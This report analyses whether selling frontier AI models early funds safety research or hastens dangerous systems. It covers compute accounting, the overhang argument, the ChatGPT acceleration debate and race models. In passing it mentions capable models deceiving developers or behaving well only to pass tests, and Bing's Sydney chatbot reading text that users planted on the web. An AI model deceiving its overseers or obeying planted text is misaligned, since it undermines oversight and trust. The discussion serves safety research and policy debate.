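# Does selling frontier AI early buy time for safety and fundamental research, or shorten it?

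## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the best-known ones, and Fortune (2026) also counts xAI and Meta among the competitors. A training process adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Because engineers don't write the model's behaviour by hand, they have to find out afterwards how it behaves. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

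AI companies sell access to frontier models while research on how the models work and how to make them safe is unfinished. This report calls that early commercialisation. Some people in the field think the income pays for the research that will make later, more dangerous models safe. Others think selling brings those models sooner and deprives the research of resources. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "buying time" means.

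### What a laboratory does with its compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's use of compute into three categories.

The first is serving customers. Running a finished model is called inference, and customers pay for it through chat assistant subscriptions, coding tools, or a metered connection that lets their own software send requests to the model.

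Capability research is work meant to make models more powerful. The training runs that produce named models are the smaller part of this work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs used roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to other work, including smaller trial runs, artificial training data and models that the company never released.

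Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing for dangerous behaviour.

A chip can be used for capability research, safety research or customers, but only one at a time. Gan's baseline assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Real laboratories depart from this split. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and development compute as on its own inference. Anthropic's registration statement for going public, as quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, customers and internal use. A sale therefore occupies chips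 that researchers could have used today, but it also brings in money for more chips later.

The three uses also overlap. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that laboratories publish regular accounts of their compute. Their sample account has a separate box for customer traffic that the laboratory later trains on. That compute both serves a paying customer and improves the next model. The account also has lines for idle chips and for the automatic monitors that check customers' requests for misuse, which don't fit any of Gan's three uses very well.

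### The two claims

Defenders of early sales argue that useful safety research needs frontier models to work on. Anthropic's reasons for this view in 2023 included that many of the most serious problems might only arise in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques do not work on small models. Frontier models are very expensive: Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Customers can pay bills of that size, but few donors could. Defenders add that customers use models in ways their developers never thought of, which reveals faults while the stakes are still fairly low. In their view, a laboratory that refused to sell would fall behind and end up studying other people's old models, while less careful companies built the new ones.

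Critics argue that a successful AI product attracts money and rivals and so creates a race, in which each laboratory gains from being first and moves faster than the laboratories would choose together. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, its hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue set off what Epoch AI describes as a massive investment boom in AI computing infrastructure. A company that sells models also can't easily stop improving them, because the leaders' advantage is small enough, Epoch AI notes, that it would be hard to hold a market with a fixed level of capability. On this view, the income goes mostly into capability research, and safety and fundamental research are crowded out, meaning that staff, compute and attention shift to work that makes money sooner. Critics conclude that dangerous systems arrive earlier and are less well understood when they do.

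In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind the frontier. It said it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research at first, and began selling it after the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. Building a frontier model and selling it are therefore separate decisions, though the cost of building one creates strong pressure to sell it.

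### Two meanings of buying time

Let T be the date when a laboratory anywhere first has a system that could do catastrophic and irreversible damage if it were unsafe. Buying time can mean delaying T or getting more useful research done before T, whenever T falls.

These are different, and a policy can increase one while reducing the other. Early sales could bring T forward by years and still increase the research done before it, if the income were large enough and enough of it reached the right people. A laboratory could also help delay T, but the extra years would be wasted if nobody funded research during them.

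Evidence of acceleration therefore does not settle the question. If a critic proves that ChatGPT brought T forward, a defender of early sales can accept the proof and reply that safety research has grown by more than enough to compensate. That reply may be wrong, but the critic has to examine the research to show it. A defender who points to a large safety team also has to consider how many years that team will now have.

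### An accounting

A simple sum keeps the two meanings apart:

**research done before T = R × s, added up over every year before T**

R is the resources available in a year, measured in money or in what the money buys. The share s is the fraction of R that goes to the kind of research in question. For safety research, when the resource is compute, s is the laboratory's safety share.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without early sales, the field has 1 unit of resources a year, devotes 20 percent of it to safety research, and has 10 years before T. With early sales, it has 10 units a year, but the safety share drops to 6 percent and T arrives after 4 years.

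| | Resources a year | Share | Years before T | Total if output is proportional to spending | Total if output follows the square root of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early sales | 1 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Early sales | 10 | 6% | 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

In the proportional column, early sales leave the field six fewer years and cut the safety share by more than two-thirds, but the total is still higher with them, at 2.4 versus 2.0. The break-even share is 5 percent (2.0 ÷ (10 × 4)), so a further fall of little more than one percentage point would reverse the result.

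In the last column, ten times the money no longer buys ten times the research. Yearly output instead rises with the square root of the resources spent on safety. Without sales, it is √0.2, or about 0.45 a year, for ten years; with sales, it is √0.6, or about 0.77 a year, for four. The totals are about 4.5 and 3.1, so waiting produces considerably more research. (The two columns use different units, so totals can be compared only within a column.) To break even, laboratories with early sales would now have to devote 12.5 percent to safety research, more than twice the share in the example.

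The result reverses because total output grows in proportion to the number of years but only with the square root of yearly spending, so a tenfold budget multiplies each year's output by only a little over three. The square root is one of many possible assumptions. If output rises with spending raised to some other power, early sales increase total output in this example when that power is above about 0.83 and reduce it when the power is lower.

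Nobody knows what the true power is. Economists approach such questions with a production function, which takes the quantity of each input and returns the total value produced (METR, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies one of the most common forms, the Cobb-Douglas function, to AI research. This form raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Ten times the compute with the same researchers then gives about 2.8 times the progress. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress, because the two powers add up to one. On this equation, how much progress money can buy depends heavily on whether it can buy good researchers, human or artificial,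 as readily as it buys chips.

Tadepalli's equation describes software progress in general, and safety research may respond to money differently. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute (some comes from studying models already in use, for example) and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

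Two complications, however, favour selling early. The first is that the sum counts a year of research on weak models the same as a year on strong ones, an assumption Anthropic rejects in its argument for frontier models. Suppose that without early sales, the models in the first six of the ten years are too primitive to show the problems that matter, so those years count for half. The proportional total then falls from 2.0 to 1.4, and the square-root total falls from 4.5 to about 3.1, which is level with the square-root total for early sales.

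Each row of the table also describes the whole field, which no single company controls. If one laboratory declines to sell and its rivals carry on, T may still arrive after 4 years. The abstaining laboratory then has 1 unit, a 20 percent share and 4 years, so its own research totals 0.8, against 2.4 if it had sold like the rest. Under the square root it also does worse, with about 1.8 against 3.1. So selling early could be sensible for each laboratory even if it is a mistake for the field. That is why a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or on the use of compute that binds every laboratory, keeps coming up in this debate.

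### Safety, capability and fundamental research

The share s depends on what one counts. Safety research and capability research differ in their aim. Fundamental research is work on basic questions with no product deadline, whatever its aim. Checking a model for dangerous behaviour in the week before its release is safety research but hardly fundamental. Trying to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that a person can follow is both safety research and fundamental research.

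Fundamental research can also speed up capabilities, sometimes more than anything else does. In 2019 several of Anthropic's later founders, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and compute. This research into how neural networks learn showed that making models larger would predictably improve them. Anthropic recalls that the results helped justify training GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. Understanding why a system works usually helps people improve it, and every laboratory can use a published finding.

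Safety research has the same property. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research, because later safety techniques built on it. The company classes it as "alignment capabilities", meaning new methods for making models behave well, and reserves "alignment science" for work that checks whether such methods succeed. Dean and Larsen would count the compute used for it as capability compute, because their scheme puts any compute with a positive effect on capability in that category, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to over-count capability work, because they want a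 definition that companies cannot easily evade. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact definition.

A laboratory's safety share can therefore change a good deal with no change in what its staff do all day. Anthropic published an account of its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the resulting estimate, about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026, rests on best-effort labels, as Gan points out. (That is a share of research compute only, so it does not correspond to the invented 6 percent above.)

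Work that advances both safety and capability raises s but also brings T nearer. In the proportional version of the example, early sales lose their advantage if T comes just eight months sooner, so a safety programme with large side effects on capability could shorten the time available for its own work enough to cancel that advantage.

### What the evidence can inform

The answer depends on how much money early sales bring in, what share of it goes to safety and fundamental research, the date by which that research is needed, and how well spending speeds it up. No single kind of evidence covers all four.

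- Published arguments from laboratories and their critics touch on all four, mostly as assertion.
- Economic models of racing laboratories concern the date, and how competition squeezes the share.
- Models of how one laboratory divides its compute connect the share to the date, with an assumed return on spending.
- Experiments and field studies of people in races bear on the share, since they test whether competitors skimp on careful work.
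- Company accounts give the money.
- Disclosures about safety and long-term research give the share, subject to the labelling problem.
- The record after major product releases bears on the date, through the reactions of rivals and investors.
- Laboratories that live without product sales indicate how much money is available by other routes, and what share of it reaches slow research.
- The laboratories' own calls for common limits concern the date, and whether a company that sells can still slow down.

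## Published arguments for and against selling early

Most of the case for selling early goes back to three texts: OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would take investors' money, Anthropic's 2023 essay on safety, and an essay that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published about two weeks before Anthropic's. They contain arguments for something close to early sales (investment, access to large models, a gradual transition), but not quite for early sales themselves. The reader has to supply a premise about customers, which is often the weak point in the argument.

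### Money that donors will not give

OpenAI (2019) explained why it created OpenAI LP, the company that took over most of the original non-profit's staff. It reasoned that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, skilled people and supercomputers. It knew of no legal structure that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first, so it created one. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that went to the non-profit. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) gave the charity United Way, at $4.6 billion a year, as a comparison.

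This is an argument for raising money from investors, not for selling to customers. In the same announcement, OpenAI put off commercial products, hoping to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). Four months later, Microsoft still said it would invest $1 billion. The argument supports selling early only if investors lose patience or the bills outgrow what anyone will invest without seeing revenue. Both are plausible, but OpenAI claimed neither in 2019.

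Early doubts were about the profit cap. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million stake would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. A bigger problem is that a laboratory would need less money if it moved more slowly, and OpenAI wrote that it had decided to scale up much faster than it first planned. So the argument shows how much money it takes to stay at the frontier, but not whether safety research has to happen there.

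OpenAI answered the worry about pace by saying it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritise. That promise suits a world with one or two serious projects. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes Altman's 2025 letter proposing to replace the capped-profit structure, in which he wrote that the structure had made sense when one dominant AGI effort looked likely.

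*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put OpenAI's revenue at more than $13 billion a year and its planned spending on computing infrastructure at an estimated $1 trillion. Revenue of that size can't pay for the planned infrastructure, but it can attract investors who will. If so, the first argument for early sales (they raise capital for research) and the first argument against them (they draw capital into a race) are about the same investment.

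### Access to frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research progresses mainly by experiment, that many of the experiments need large models, and that at least one institution that puts safety first must therefore work with them. It said that some problems and techniques appear only at scale, that researchers need to see how a safety method changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need large models to prove it.

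This reasoning supports selling early only if a company needs customers to afford access, a premise it leaves unstated. The premise was false for Anthropic in 2022, when it could keep the first Claude for research before it had a product on the market. It is close to true in 2026, because Anthropic's computing bills are now so high that it could hardly do the same.

Some evidence for the rest of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work and also listed what had gone wrong. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as debate (models argue with each other so that a person can judge a hard question), to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Most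 of the follow-up to RLHF also went badly on GPT-3 and started to work only later.

That supports Anthropic's premise. But Christiano also drew from it what he called the most compelling argument against the impact of his own work, which is that safety researchers could have waited for other people to build the larger models and meanwhile worked on whatever succeeds at small scale.

In his notes on Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company never discusses its own incentives or those of its founders, funders and employees, although all of them would face strong pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it does not explain how its conduct would affect other laboratories. Anthropic had conceded the trade-off in general terms, and it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety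 standards. This answers Matuschak only in part, because it shows that Anthropic recognized the pressure but not that it would keep its commitments under that pressure.

Anthropic's own research programme in 2023 also depended less on frontier models than the argument implies. Its team had interpretability results from vision models and small language models, and it planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to do harm. How much safety research needs the largest models is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by research direction.

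The argument for selling early to gain access to frontier models also depends on how hard AI safety is. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are nearly good enough already, so access to the frontier adds little. In the pessimistic ones, no technique will work, and frontier research is useful mainly as evidence for stopping, which a company would have to publish even though it counts against its own product. The access argument therefore applies mainly to the intermediate scenarios.

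### Learning from use

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) made the fullest case for releasing models to the public. He argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI would therefore release successively stronger systems, watch what happened and correct its course while the stakes were still low. He did not want developers to have only one chance to get things right. He argued that release would also give people and governments time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation.

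A case from the same month supports him. Readers of Christiano's essay had been arguing about whether RLHF made much practical difference, and Christiano had cited side-by-side comparisons of two OpenAI models that showed a real but modest effect. Then Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, which behaved far worse in public than ChatGPT. Some readers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while others blamed poor training data, so Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF but better evidence about testing. As one reader put it, average scores on tame questions may be a poor guide to how a system behaves when hostile users attack it, and some of Sydney's users were planting text on the web for it to find.

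This argument is in tension with the one about access. If the most serious problems arise only near human level, customers who use weaker models will not run into them. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Customers would be equally satisfied with a model that behaves well because it is safe and one that behaves well because misbehaviour wouldn't yet succeed. Developers can learn a lot from customer use about misuse, ordinary errors and social effects, but little about deliberate deception by a capable system, which is a large part of what people fear at T.

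Some critics add that product pressure leads developers to hide faults instead of fixing them, because RLHF removes answers that look bad and leaves those that look fine but aren't. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. He also doubted that visible faults force anyone to fix the underlying problems, and thought companies would have used cruder fixes without RLHF.

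In 2026, advocates of companies that sell safety tools went further and argued that revenue is itself a test. A purchase shows that a tool meets a need, they said, while a grant-funded group can spend years on the wrong problem. But customers pay for protection against their own losses, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing.

Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, including the acceleration of an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. He did not say how anyone would measure the balance.

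### The compute overhang

Altman's essay contained a second argument. AGI could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff (here, the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors) could be fast or slow. In the passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was soon and slow. One reason was that an early start leaves less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused compute that would allow a sudden jump in capability. Spelled out, the argument runs:

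1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone sells AI.
2. If AI developers hold back, the compute they could have used accumulates.
3. Whoever finally uses it gets a sudden jump in capability.
4. A sudden jump leaves less time than a gradual climb for finding faults and adapting.
5. So it is safer for AI to advance now, at the pace that chips allow.

An advocate of early sales then adds that products keep developers moving at that pace.

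Readers in the same discussion disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI comes soon, it will come while laboratories are still using a small part of the compute they could get, so the overhang will be large. Another replied that Altman must be thinking of a delay, since after ten more years of better hardware, a small cluster or even a laptop might be enough to run AGI. The objector agreed that this made sense, but pointed out that working steadily for ten years is different from stopping for ten years and then building AGI almost at once. On the most sensible reading, then, the argument counts against stopping and restarting, but much less against going slowly throughout.

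Two months before Altman's essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had identified the crucial assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which is that the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year. If so, pushing ahead now forces slower progress later. Powerful AI arrives on the same date, but researchers spend more of the time before it with informative models.

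Christiano's version of the argument concerns money more than chips. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because he thought slowing AI now would lead to faster scaling later, from a lower level of spending. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the compute available for such a run grows fourfold a year while AI products sell. The industry then reaches the threshold in five years. If chips accumulate at that rate regardless of sales, holding back achieves nothing and Altman is right. After five years the chips are there, and somebody can increase the compute used in a training run 1,000-fold in a single step.

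Suppose that without AI products, only the price of computing keeps improving, so that a dollar buys 40 percent more each year. Suppose also that whoever ends the restraint can raise spending tenfold overnight. The threshold is then almost 14 years away, and the last factor of ten comes all at once. With early sales, the last factor of ten takes about 20 months, but the threshold arrives nearly nine years sooner.

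The real world looks more like the second case. The chips that matter are mostly specialised, and their buyers pay with money from AI customers and from investors who expect more AI customers. Some progress would continue without that money, because phones, games and ordinary data centres also need chips. One participant in a later LessWrong debate imagined 20 years without serious investment in AI, with the cost of computing halving every two and a half years. A $7 trillion project would then cost about $27 billion. That is a real overhang, but it takes two decades to build. Over five years, the same rate gives a factor of four, which the industry in the example above covers in a year.

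Historical cases give the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases in which a technology leapt forward after a crucial input, such as engines for vehicles, had advanced ahead of it, and finds no clear examples. A comment under the article allows a partial exception for land speed records, where the leap didn't last. The analogy with AI is loose, though, because a company with idle data centres can start a training run quite quickly, while turning a stockpile of steel into a bridge takes much longer. The article also acknowledges that nobody knows whether very rapid growth would follow a pause in AI.

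Altman's later conduct bears directly on the first premise. By 2024 he was trying to raise money to greatly expand chip production, and there was talk of $7 trillion. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that anyone who feared a surplus of compute should not be adding to it, and later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

Altman's defenders in that debate, including the man with the 20-year scenario, replied that chips made for AI go straight into use, so no unused stock builds up. They said developers see how each larger system behaves before they build the next. They also argued that the chips suit one kind of network, so a radically different system could not easily run on them. A critic answered that even if each chip is less flexible, there would be vastly more of them. He added that more chips could make the takeoff end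 sooner without changing when it starts.

Altman's overhang argument depends on the premise that chips accumulate whatever AI companies do. If that were true, nobody would need to raise trillions of dollars to get them made, so his fundraising is evidence that supply follows demand from AI companies. Several readers also decided that the overhang was just an excuse for what Altman wanted to do anyway. Perhaps it was, but this objection is weaker because an insincere argument can still be sound.

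Sales can even create an overhang. In Gan's baseline, customers use almost as much of a laboratory's compute as capability research does, so a laboratory that turned its customers away could nearly double the compute for its capability research at once, using chips the customers had paid for. An AI crash might create a larger overhang. Li (2026), in a paper for the Federal Reserve, observes that earlier technologies of this importance, including railways, often brought heavy overinvestment and left behind a great deal of surplus capital. Cheap data centres left by an AI crash would be a compute overhang, at least until their chips went out of date.

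The overhang argument still applies to a rule that froze the training of AI models but not chip production. Such a rule would build up a much larger overhang by the time it ended than one that slowed both.

### Products as advertisements

Critics mainly argue that selling early makes T come sooner. Investors and rival companies don't know exactly what AI can do, and when a successful product shows them, they put in money and staff. The most careful attempt to quantify this effect is in the comments on Christiano's essay, published two months after ChatGPT launched.

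Christiano was responding to the charge that RLHF had sped up the arrival of dangerous models by making models more useful and profitable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He believed that RLHF accounted for most of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research, partly because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

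When Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, Habryka explained his estimate. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought market conditions and successful products might change that total by about half from one year to the next, and he attributed about half of that change, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. To him, $10 billion seemed modest for ChatGPT, the most successful of those products.

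Christiano then accepted the $10 billion figure, since it was only 2 to 5 percent of such a broad total, but he did not share the alarm. He estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he thought OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race. Another reader thought that the investment totals were inflated and that the major companies might spend about $50 billion between them. The $10 billion would be a fifth of that, and Christiano's rate for converting investment into time would then give about two months.

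Both men presented these figures as guesses, and the figures differ by less than the tone of the debate suggests. In the proportional version of the previous section's invented example, early sales lost their advantage once T came eight months sooner. Habryka's highest figure is under four months, but he was estimating the effect of one release, and a laboratory that sells AI keeps releasing products. Neither man thought that only the date mattered. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more. Habryka worried most about the number of companies, because he thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing laboratories and expected regulation to become harder once both had committed themselves. Another reader expected regulation to become easier, arguing that very large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't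 afford to follow.

Christiano's main defence was that ChatGPT mattered because people had underestimated existing models, and that they would soon have realised this anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Grace's essay gives a reason to be careful with that kind of claim, because it shows that valuable things can go unused for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

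A company can't consistently take credit for early safety research and then dismiss the acceleration from an early release as inevitable. One reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and had done harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. Both points are right, and they apply equally to releasing a product.

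OpenAI had made a closely related model available to developers a few days before it released ChatGPT. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact largely to its form, since it was built for conversation and almost anyone could try it. If he was right, the advertising effect depends on how a company sells as well as on whether it sells. A laboratory that quietly supplied businesses might earn part of the income while doing less to set off the race. Neither side of the exchange pursued this possibility.

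### Customers and slow research

The crowding-out argument against selling early is that commercial work draws a laboratory's limited supply of able people and chips away from basic research. Customers' problems come with deadlines and prices, whereas basic questions have neither, and nobody outside the laboratory complains if they wait another three months. Managers who respond to visible demand will therefore keep moving people from basic research to customers' problems, and no single move will look like a mistake. OpenAI partly conceded this in 2019, when it said that it could build the most value by working exclusively on new technology and not on products.

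Christiano gives a small example in his history of his own team. Once RLHF on language models looked ready for production, some members began applying it to products, and their effort grew into a separate team. The others moved on to settings where people need AI help to judge an answer. One could argue that product work took researchers away from the harder problem, or that it gained its own team and the research continued. It is hard to choose between these readings without knowing who would otherwise have joined which team.

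Even if selling early reduces research's share of a company's budget, a smaller share of a much larger budget can still fund more research, as long as the money can bring in more researchers. If only a few hundred people can do safety and fundamental research, and product teams want the same people, a richer company mostly raises their pay and moves them between jobs.

Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. Anthropic hoped that if alignment research made models more valuable, other developers would invest more in it. In 2026, some writers went further and argued that commercial pressure will bring companies to a certain level of safety spending anyway, that this level rises after every public incident, and that a donor who funds the same kind of work therefore mostly saves the companies money.

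If they are right, sales crowd out some kinds of safety research more than others. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its model from insulting people or leaking their data. It has much weaker commercial reasons to find out whether a model behaves well only to pass its tests, which Anthropic described as one of the most valuable things interpretability could reveal. So a laboratory might keep devoting about the same share of its work to safety while doing less of the slowest safety research.

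### When a year is worth most

Christiano believed that the great majority of effective safety work would happen once people had systems much closer to dangerous, because only then could they produce and study realistic examples of deception. Many defenders of early sales agree, and conclude that the early years matter less for safety, so developers should move fast now and slow down near the end. As Grace set out the reasoning, a developer that can slow down only by a certain amount, for instance because its lead over competitors is limited, may do best to save that slowdown for later.

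But a developer can slow down only by as much as its lead, and if the critics are right about advertising, products reduce leads. Suppose that a month of research near the end is worth three months now, and that early sales bring T forward by two years and cut the leader's margin over its rivals from 18 months to 6. Measured in months of research at today's value, the developer loses 24 from the earlier T and 36 from the smaller lead. These numbers are invented, but the more valuable late research is, the more a laboratory loses by attracting rivals early. Defenders of early sales rely on the premise that late research is more valuable, so this is one of the better arguments against them. They can answer it by denying that products attract rivals, or by finding a way to slow down that doesn't depend on a lead, such as a common rule.

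One of Christiano's readers doubted the premise, because more advanced AI may help with safety research but also helps reckless people, and the reader would trust it less the more advanced it was. Grace pointed out that some benefits of time don't depend on the quality of the models. Relations between governments change, public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020, and a year's delay might persuade people to allow several more. An early year is about as useful for these purposes as a late one. She found the arguments for speed plausible but thought they could all go either way, and she knew of no decisive analysis. According to a later review of her essay, slowing AI became a much more common aim around the time she published it, though the reviewer had mixed feelings about the results.

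The remaining reply is that a laboratory that holds back only hands the lead to someone worse. Grace tested this argument in a spreadsheet. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability, and a developer that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. Half of that developer's safety work still benefits the rival, and unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of destroying humanity. The developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace considered the model flawed and sensitive to its settings, and racing is the better choice under other plausible numbers.

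## Economic models of racing laboratories

Grace's spreadsheet is a simple race model. Economists have built more detailed ones, in which several developers compete to build a powerful and dangerous system. The modeller decides what each competitor can choose and what it gains or loses from each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave every competitor worse off than if they had all agreed to choose differently. These models are useful for working out what follows from an assumption, but not for estimating how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is itself an assumption the modeller makes.

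### Skill and risk-taking

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

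The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the most skilful team usually wins regardless of its safety precautions, so a team gains little by skimping on them. If μ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

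**s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)**

If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

More knowledge also increases the danger. With full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

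| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. With full enmity, meaning that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which makes a disaster 70 percent likely.

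Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. A later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022) conflicts more directly with their results on knowledge. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), it found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

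A successful AI product plausibly attracts new teams and shows rivals how good the seller is, and both increase the danger in Armstrong's model. But the model doesn't include time or money. It assigns each team's skill at random, and income can't improve it. The model is therefore relevant to how careful the winner will be, but not to when T comes.

### When more resources make a race safer

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

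Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and that doom means a loss of 300 for every firm, whoever causes it. If doom is 30 percent likely, reaching AGI is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 to the winner, who would prefer that nobody had built it. But if a rival builds AGI with the same risk, the firm faces an expected loss of 90 with no chance of the prize. Losing 20 is better than losing 90, so the firm races. Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase *The Suicide Region*, applies similar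 reasoning to the United States and China.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner. The risk that it is catastrophic falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more.

The direction probably changes because firms' motives depend on how many competitors they have. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having for its own sake, and extra resources bring it closer. A firm then has good reason to keep an accident from ruining what it stands to gain, and it can do more safety work without slowing down. In a crowded market, a firm races because somebody else would otherwise get there, not because it wants AGI for its own sake. If every firm has more resources, its rivals become faster, so it spends its own extra resources on keeping up.

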